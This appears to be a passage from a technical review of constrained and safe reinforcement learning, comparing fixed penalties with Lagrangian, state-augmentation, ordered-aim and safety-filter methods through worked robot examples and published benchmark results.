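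Training can also run into the cycle described above. Parthasarathy and colleagues stop adjusting the multiplier when the plan's cost is within a chosen tolerance below the limit. The robot with the 90.5-point middle route switches between failure rates of 10% and 0.1%, so with an exact planner and any tolerance under 0.9 percentage points, the adjustments would never stop. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that the multiplier converges to its correct value, but convergence does not guarantee that any single plan meets the stopping rule.

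### Adding the cost so far to the state

Some requirements apply to each run. For example, an electric van must not use more than one full battery in a day, however little it uses on other days. To respect such a limit, the planner's decisions must depend on how much charge the van has already used. A standard remedy is to add that total to the state, so that "at the depot with 40% used" and "at the depot with 90% used" are different states.

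For example, a van has a budget of one unit of charge, and the first leg of its trip uses either zero units or one, with equal probability. An optional errand after that leg uses one unit and earns 10 points. If the van tracks how much charge it has used, it can run the errand whenever the first leg used none, and it earns 5 points on average. Without tracking, it must always skip the errand to be sure of staying within the budget.

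McMahan and Zhu study budgets that must hold at every moment of every run, which they call anytime constraints. Recharging counts as a negative cost, so a van that needs 120% of a battery for a trip and recharges by 50% on arrival has a final total of only 70%, but it breaks down on the way. Their algorithm starts from the initial state with nothing used and lists the combinations of state and total cost so far that the machine can reach. In each combination, it allows only the actions whose highest possible cost still fits the budget. This leaves an ordinary planning problem without a limit, so any standard method can solve it, and the best policy never needs to randomise. If no policy can stay within the budget, the algorithm returns "Infeasible".

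Recording the battery level as part of the state increases the number of states. If the program records it in whole percentage points, each original state becomes at most 101 states. If each step can add a different fractional amount to the running total, the number of possible totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu offer an approximation that rounds the totals and may exceed the budget slightly. With two separate budgets, even finding a plan that respects both is NP-hard.

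*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) combines the recorded total cost with a penalty. The penalty is zero for a run that stays within the limit and λ times the run's whole cost for one that exceeds it. With a limit of 4, a run with a cost of 3 gets no penalty and a run with a cost of 5 gets a penalty of 5λ, whereas a Lagrangian method would penalize both.

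They give a size of λ that is always sufficient to keep the average cost within the limit:

λ ≥ (best reward with no limit − best reward if every run must stay within the limit) / φ

Here φ is the limit minus the most that runs within the limit can contribute to the average cost. The formula guarantees a plan that meets the limit, but that plan may be far from the best one.

Jiang and colleagues give an example with three paths and a cost limit of 4. Two of the paths earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. They require the policy to keep some randomness and raise λ in small steps until the policy meets the limit. This happens at λ = 1.1 with their penalty and at λ = 2.6 with the ordinary Lagrangian penalty. Both penalties give the same policy, which earns 4 points on average. Taking a cost-5 path on half of all runs and the third path on the rest would also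 meet the limit, with an average cost of exactly 4, and would earn 5.5 points on average.

If the policy doesn't have to keep any randomness, the formula gives λ = (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5, although any λ above 1 is enough.

For the delivery robot, the method works the same way as an ordinary penalty. A failed trip counts as 1 against a limit of 0.01, so every failed trip exceeds the limit and incurs the penalty λ. The formula gives (100 − 0)/0.01 = 10,000, and with that penalty the robot takes the long route instead of the better middle one. If the robot is not allowed to stay put, no plan keeps every trip within the limit, and the formula gives no value.

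Jiang and colleagues also tested different penalty sizes on a grid. An earlier version of the work, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), describes the grid as eight squares by eight, with 100 points for reaching the goal, a loss of 1 point per step, and pits that each add between 1 and 1.5 to the cost. The average cost had to stay at or below 2. Penalty sizes (λ) of 1, 5 and 10 all gave high rewards within that limit, while 0.001 did hardly better than no penalty.

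A tenfold range of good values is encouraging, but the test shows only that the boundary lies somewhere between 0.001 and 1. The learner also avoided actions whose predicted total cost was over the limit, so the penalty was not its only protection. In the main algorithms, λ starts high and shrinks by 5%, down to a minimum, whenever all recent runs have stayed within the limit. The earlier version says the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each task.

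### Dead ends and ordered aims

A dead end is a state from which the machine can no longer reach its goal. It may be a safe state, such as a delivery robot being stuck in a broken lift. If the robot loses one point at every step and the run ends only at the goal, a robot in a dead end loses points forever. Any plan that might lead to a dead end therefore has an infinite expected loss, so all such plans tie, just as risky plans do under an infinite penalty.

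One solution is a fixed dead-end penalty D, which lets the planner give up at any time and lose D points. The size of D then matters in the same way as the size of P. With D = 500, the robot gives up on an address 600 steps away, even if it is certain to get there. It prefers a plan that loses 200 points and succeeds 99.9% of the time to one that loses 50 points and succeeds 99% of the time only if D is above 150/0.009, or about 16,700.

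The planner can instead put the aims in order, first finding the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal and then looking for the lowest-cost plan that achieves it. This method needs no exchange rate between cost and the probability of success, and it would choose the 99.9% plan and visit the distant address.

The first aim has to be reaching the goal. If the first aim were avoiding failure, the delivery robot would stay in its dock, where it never fails. Ranked by successful deliveries, the long route is the best option and staying in the dock is the worst.

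The second stage can also fail, because the robot may never set off. While it waits in its dock, it still has a 99.9% chance of delivering the parcel later, so waiting does not seem to reduce its chances. If waiting is free, a program that compares only the value of the next action may choose it at every step. A linear programme avoids this if its second stage includes a constraint that the total probability of reaching the goal must be 99.9%, because waiting forever would violate that constraint.

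Ordered aims have the same drawback as an extremely large penalty. The planner would accept any loss on the second aim to raise the success rate from 99.9% to 99.9001%, even though a difference that small may be an error in the model. Designers can allow some slack, for instance by accepting every plan within 0.1 percentage points of the best success rate. The first aim then becomes a limit again, but one that at least one plan is sure to meet.

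### When no plan meets the limit

A designer can easily set a limit that no plan can meet. If the delivery robot may not stay put and the limit is 0.05%, none of its routes qualifies. A linear programme solver reports this at once. A Lagrangian method keeps raising the multiplier, by 0.25 points per round with a step size of 500, and for a long time this looks the same as slow progress towards a solution. A planner with a fixed penalty always returns a plan. With P = 1,000 it picks the long route, which is the safest available, but gives no warning that this route breaks the limit.

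The designer can find out whether any policy meets the limit by first minimising the failure probability alone, as Geibel and Wysotzki do. The minimum here is 0.1%, which is above the limit, so the designer can relax the limit, add a safer route or decide not to use the robot.

The limit can also become impossible to meet during a trip, for example if someone pushes the robot into a busy corridor. The robot then needs a fallback, such as minimising the remaining risk or using a soft constraint.

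### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each of the policy's actions before the machine carries it out. If the action could lead to a violation, the filter replaces it with the closest safe action. This suits requirements that must always hold, but a filter that checks one action at a time cannot allocate an allowed 1% failure probability across a whole trip.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested such a filter on a small drone flying a figure of eight. In the simulation, the filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. It accepted an action only if the planned path stayed within the constraints and ended in a set of states where a simple backup controller could keep the drone safe. Without that last condition, a plan this short could end in a state where a later violation was unavoidable.

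A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, which makes the drone jerk back and forth. Training therefore also included the filter and subtracted a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction. For comparison, other policies were trained without the filter and with a fixed penalty β for each violation. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
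|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no policy broke a constraint in the final simulated tests. The penalty weight α could therefore affect only how well the drone flew, and a thousandfold change in it moved the return by less than 12 points. The best filtered policy scored less than 4 points above the best unfiltered one, a small gap given the standard deviation of about 14. The filter mainly made a difference to violations during training, where its effect was large. These violations matter most when the training is done on a real machine.

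With the filter switched off, every policy broke constraints, including those with heavy penalties. The policies with a small α depended on the filter so much that they could barely fly the course without it. A correction penalty can make a policy easier to filter, but in these tests the filter was still needed.

The filter's reliability depends on its model, and it needs an upper limit on how far the real drone can deviate from the model's prediction. For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues replaced the largest deviation they had measured, 0.127, with a statistical estimate of 0.052, because there were many outliers. Some measured deviations exceeded that estimate, so the strict guarantee no longer holds. They also softened the constraints so that the filter could always find an answer, which accounts for the few violations during training in the simulation. Computing time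 per training step also rose, from 2–3 milliseconds to 12–15.

### Choosing a limit and estimating the risk

A designer who replaces a penalty with a limit still has to choose a number, and may have no particular reason to prefer 1% to 0.9%. The limit's dual variable in a linear programme helps by showing how quickly the average score changes with the limit. If the original delivery robot may mix routes, raising the limit from 1% to 1.1% adds 0.09 points per trip, and lowering it to 0.9% loses 0.22. If the robot has to use a single route, lowering the limit even to 0.99% rules out the middle route and loses two points.

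Errors in the estimated risk can harm a constrained plan more than a penalised one, because the best constrained plan tends to use up the whole limit. If the short route fails on 20% of trips instead of the estimated 10%, the mixture that takes it once in eleven trips fails 1.9% of the time, almost twice the limit. A robot with P = 150 and the 90.5-point middle route always takes the long route, so this error doesn't affect it. A designer who distrusts the estimates can plan with a stricter limit than the real one, but this loses some reward.

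A limit on an average can also allow rare disasters, in line with the objection by Ermon and colleagues. An average damage of 100 dollars per trip could mean a scratch on every trip or a million-dollar accident once in 10,000 trips. Zhitnikov and Indelman similarly object to limiting the overall probability of failure when a robot is unsure where it is, because that probability is an average over possible sensor readings and can be low even if some of them would leave the robot in serious danger. They instead require the robot to be safe enough at every step, by its own estimate, after all but a small fraction of the possible readings.

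De Nijs and Stuckey study machines that share a resource. Suppose 100 robots share a power supply that can serve 50 at once. If each robot independently draws power half of the time, the average demand is 50, so the plan meets a limit on the average, but the supply is overloaded about 46% of the time. To keep the overload probability below 1%, the average demand has to fall to about 39. A standard inequality for sums of independent events gives a safe value of about 35 without simulation, but this is stricter than necessary.

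If the supply must never be overloaded, finding the best joint plan is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be worse than NP-hard. De Nijs and Stuckey therefore start from a plan that meets the limit only on average, monitor the risk of an overload as the robots carry it out, and replan whenever that risk gets too high.

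## Penalties and constrained methods compared in experiments

The constrained methods described so far can find plans that a fixed penalty misses, but they add parts that may fail in practice. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly by testing learning programs in simulators. Many of the "penalty methods" in these tests use the risk limit as an input, so their results don't always apply to a fixed P.

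### Twenty coefficients against twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues give the most direct test of a fixed coefficient against one that adjusts itself. A simple model has to sort 400 points into two classes of 200 each, and its average predicted probability of the first class must be at least 70%. Only half the points belong to that class, so meeting the requirement costs accuracy. They took 20 numbers between 0 and 100 and used each one both as a penalty coefficient and as the step size of a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the coefficient during training. Some of the results were:

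| Value | Probability (accuracy) as a coefficient | Probability (accuracy) as a step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% (99.8%) | 59.6% (96.3%) |
| 0.01 | 50.0% (99.8%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 1 | 54.2% (99.5%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 2.15 | 75.0% (74.0%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 4.6 | 88.9% (50.3%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |
| 100 | 99.5% (50.0%) | 70.0% (84.3%) |

None of the 20 coefficients came within one percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The five that missed were the smallest. One of them was zero, which never changes the multiplier. With the other four, the multiplier grew too slowly to reach its final value in 10,000 training steps.

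The six largest coefficients met the requirement, which allows any probability above 70%, but they raised the probability more than necessary and the model lost accuracy. With a coefficient of 2.15, the model was right 74% of the time, ten points lower than with the Lagrangian method. With larger coefficients, its accuracy was only slightly above 50%.

The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the grid values 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search may well find a suitable coefficient in that gap. Judging by the results at 1.83 and 2.15, the coefficient would have to be within about 0.06 of 1.83 to land within one percentage point of the target. Bisection would probably find one in a few more runs. Each run took less than six seconds, so the search would take very little time here, unlike with a large network. Adjusting the multiplier added only about 5% to the time of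 each run.

The task involves no danger and no sequence of decisions, so the test provides evidence about tuning but doesn't measure how often a penalised robot fails. Lagrangian methods also work on much larger problems. Ramirez and colleagues cite *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2024), which uses one to hold a language model to a safety threshold.

### Robots with an average cost limit of 25

Recent comparisons in robotics often use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots that receive a task reward and a separate cost. In its velocity tasks, the robot earns reward by running and incurs a cost for running too fast. In its navigation tasks, the robot has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run, and a navigation run lasts 1,000 steps. A robot can therefore enter a hazard on every run and still pass, so these tests concern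 limited risk rather than the "never fail" requirement.

In 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called IP3O. An earlier method, P3O, penalises only the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit, so it gives the policy no reason to keep a margin. IP3O adds one. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is

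ηx when x is at least 0

ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is below 0

The second line is negative, so a policy below the limit receives a bonus. The bonus grows with the margin but never exceeds ηα. This bound is meant to stop the robot from becoming so cautious that it abandons its task.

Hazra and colleagues state that any η at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier gives a solution of the constrained problem. The earlier one-variable example, minimising (x − 3)² with x at or below 1, contradicts this. Its multiplier is 4, but with η = 8 and α = 0.5, the bonus moves the best x from 1 to about 0.72 and raises the original cost from 4 to 5.2. P3O's penalty would leave x at 1. A second theorem allows for a loss that grows with η and α, which fits the example better.

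The experiments compared IP3O with nine other methods, including P3O, constrained methods and a learner that ignored the cost. IP3O violated the cost limit least overall on the velocity tasks and on a third collection, Bullet Safety Gym, though it gave up some reward on Bullet Safety Gym. On the navigation tasks it often exceeded the limit but earned competitive or higher returns. The results appear as learning curves, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

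The choice of α explains part of this pattern. Hazra and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the velocity tasks, 0.1 for navigation and 1 for Bullet Safety Gym. When they varied α on two of the velocity tasks, 0.1 gave more reward than 0.5 but led to frequent violations. The limit of 25 is meant to determine how much cost is acceptable, but in practice α partly determines it too. Adjusting α until the policy behaves acceptably is much like searching for P.

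Belouadah and colleagues published a larger comparison of 12 methods on nine tasks in 2026. Their own method, CSPO, is the combination of a multiplier and a squared penalty described earlier. They trained each method five times on each task with different random seeds and averaged the last 100 of 500 training rounds, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The table gives the return for four of the methods, with the cost in brackets.

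| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,124 (26.6) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,270 (30.4) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,826 (23.8) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 186 (27.1) | 1,340 (12.1) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 45 (25.6) | 42 (19.2) |
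| CarButton | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | 1.1 (34.7) | 0.1 (24.2) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.4 (27.1) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.9 (28.6) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.4 (27.5) | 20.2 (24.6) |

PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable multiplier to PPO, a common learning method. IPO uses a logarithmic penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit. In these experiments, that penalty had the same weight on every task. EPO trains a second network to set the penalty.

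IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian on four, EPO on one (by 0.2) and CSPO on none. IPO's poor result is weak evidence against fixed weights, because the method uses a logarithm that has no value once the cost has passed the limit, so it needs a starting policy that already meets the limit. IPO, P3O and IP3O also all use the cost of the whole policy and the limit of 25, instead of simply subtracting P for each unsafe state, so the results give little evidence of how a fixed P would have done.

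EPO's adaptive penalty kept the robots within the safety limit, but it earned less reward than CSPO on every task except HalfCheetah. On that task, three constrained methods that are not in the table also earned more than CSPO, each getting over 2,700 while staying within the limit.

The lead over PPO-Lagrangian is often small. On Ant, the returns are 3,232 ± 85 and 3,134 ± 92, with overlapping 95% intervals, but on Hopper the gap is large, at 1,692 ± 70 and 607 ± 475. Applying the cost limit of 25 strictly also makes some methods look worse than they are. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Humanoid was 25.5 ± 0.7, so it may have met the limit.

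The figures above describe the end of training. During training on PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted 66 rounds over the limit for CSPO and 112 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO took about three rounds to get back within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian took seven. A round is 20,000 steps, so a real robot learning this way would spend about 60,000 steps at excessive risk even with the faster recovery.

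### How far the benchmark results can be trusted

Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of CSPO's correction to 0.85 on the velocity tasks and 0.3 on the navigation tasks, but used a single penalty factor for P3O and another for IPO throughout. This favours CSPO, because a penalty factor that suits a running robot may be wrong for one that avoids hazards. The team also tried a rule that sets the correction strength automatically, which controlled the cost about as well as the hand-picked values but did not consistently produce higher reward.

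The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is cleaner, because CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when the correction is switched off. The CSPO experiments also varied PPO-Lagrangian's initial multiplier and step size, and poor choices led to long violations, large swings in cost or too much caution. Almost any step size worked in the classification test, but the robots' costs come from random runs, and a large step size makes the multiplier follow that noise, so a Lagrangian method may still need tuning.

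The two robot comparisons seem to have conflicting results for the methods they share. Both used implementations from the OmniSafe software library and a cost limit of 25. Hazra and colleagues report that two constrained methods, FOCOPS and PCPO, earned more than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but had trouble meeting the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' results, FOCOPS met the limit on HalfCheetah with a cost of 20.3 and had the best return, while PCPO met it on Ant with a cost of 18.5 and had the worst return of the methods listed. Differences in settings or training time could explain the conflict, but they would then affect the results as much as the choice of method does.

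The people who ran each comparison in this section had also proposed or advocated one of the methods. Researchers tend to know their own method best and to notice when it is badly tuned, which may favor that method but does not make the results wrong.

### Older tests in which a failure ended the run

Thomas and colleagues tested their calculated penalty on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth, a running "cheetah", had to keep its head off the ground. Any failure ended the run. They trained each method with five seeds and plotted the return against the total number of failures during training, so early mistakes counted as much as late ones.

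SMBPO earned at least as much reward as the safety-oriented methods it was compared with, with far fewer failures. Those methods were a Lagrangian method, two that combined a penalty with an estimate of risk, and Recovery RL, which hands control to a backup policy when it predicts danger.

However, SMBPO also had the advantage of a learned model of how the robot moves. It practises inside that model, where a fall does not count as a failure, while the four rival methods learned about falling only from real runs. MBPO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of model but sets the penalty to zero. It learned about as quickly as SMBPO and failed more often, so the penalty did help. But no constrained method in the test had a learned model, so comparing SMBPO with those methods does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the model.

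Thomas and colleagues did some tuning of the competing methods. They tried nine combinations of two shared safety settings on Recovery RL and used the best combination for the other methods. They then tried four values (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) of each other method's own parameter. For the Lagrangian method, the chosen value was 1 or 1,000 on each of the four tasks. These are the ends of the range, so a better value may lie outside it.

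The shared settings also made the competing methods give little weight to distant failures. Thomas and colleagues set these methods' discount factor for future failures to 0.5 or 0.6 and the amount of risk allowed to between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.6, a fall certain to happen in five steps counts as a risk of only about 0.08, well within the limit. SMBPO used a discount factor of 0.99, so the same fall kept about 95% of its weight. The experiments therefore compared SMBPO, which aimed to avoid all falls, with methods that aimed to keep short-term risk moderate.

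Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with a harder version of a navigation task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. Hitting a hazard ended the run and gave a reward of −1. They compared four methods over ten seeds:

- TRPO, an ordinary learning method that received the −1 and had no other safety measure;
- TRPO-Minmax, which replaced the −1 with a penalty estimated from the values learned so far;
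- TRPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of 0;
- CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), also with a limit of 0, which restricts each change of policy so that the predicted cost stays within the limit.

TRPO-Minmax failed far less often than the other three methods, which all learned to move quickly towards the goal and often crashed. But its return was lower, because the robot earned reward for moving towards the goal and the safer routes were less direct. TRPO and TRPO-Minmax differ only in the penalty, so a fixed penalty of 1 was clearly too small for this task.

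The failure of TRPO-Lagrangian is more surprising. With a limit of zero, each collision raises the multiplier and nothing can lower it, so the method acts as a growing penalty. In theory the penalty should eventually be large enough, but it may grow very slowly when each run can contain only one collision. With a step size of 0.035, the value Belouadah and colleagues later used for PPO-Lagrangian, a robot that crashes on half its runs would need about 570 updates to raise the penalty by 10. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that zero was the best limit they found, but the multiplier may still have grown too slowly for that limit to help much. A larger step size might have closed much of the gap.

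They also placed the robot in front of a single large pillar and replaced some of its actions with random ones. Over five seeds, TRPO-Minmax's failure rate and return hardly changed with the share of random actions, which they attributed to the simple layout. The test did not include a constrained method.

### The Safety Gym result that favoured penalties

Massiani and colleagues support the use of penalties partly by pointing out that penalty methods did better than CPO on Safety Gym, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei. The penalty methods associated with that benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, adjust the penalty during training to meet a cost limit. So even if they beat CPO, the result favors one constrained method over another, not a penalty that the designer fixes in advance.

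The ranking is less certain than the statement suggests. According to Nangue Tasse and colleagues, CPO had a lower total cost than TRPO-Lagrangian in the 2019 results. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different measures. Belouadah and colleagues' newer results support Massiani and colleagues on safety, since PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on all four navigation tasks (25.8 against 33.3 on CarButton, for example). CPO had the higher return only on CarButton and PointGoal, and it exceeded the cost limit on both.

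### Why penalties did well in some tests

Penalties succeeded most clearly in the two older tests, where any failure ended the run and the aim was to minimize failure. This fits the theory, since a penalty used for that aim only has to exceed its threshold. An average cost limit of 25, or a target of exactly 70%, requires a weight within a narrow range, which a weight chosen without regard to the task will usually miss.

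The two programs with successful penalties kept recalculating them from the rewards or values seen so far, whereas the hand-set penalty of −1 in the second test did badly. The tests therefore favour penalties scaled to the task's rewards.

Thomas and colleagues also trained SMBPO with several constant penalties and found that larger ones led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward. This doesn't follow from the theory of exact plans, in which raising a penalty that is already above the threshold changes nothing. But a program that is still learning hasn't yet identified which states are irrecoverable, and a larger penalty makes it avoid more of the states whose safety is uncertain. A penalty well above the threshold can therefore be justified if failures during training do real damage, but it mostly wastes training time if only the finished policy matters.

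Learning error also makes it hard to tell from these tests how much a fixed weight alone hurts performance. Geibel's small random problems avoided that difficulty, and weighted sums did well on them. But he tried many weights on each problem, whereas IPO used one weight for nine different tasks.
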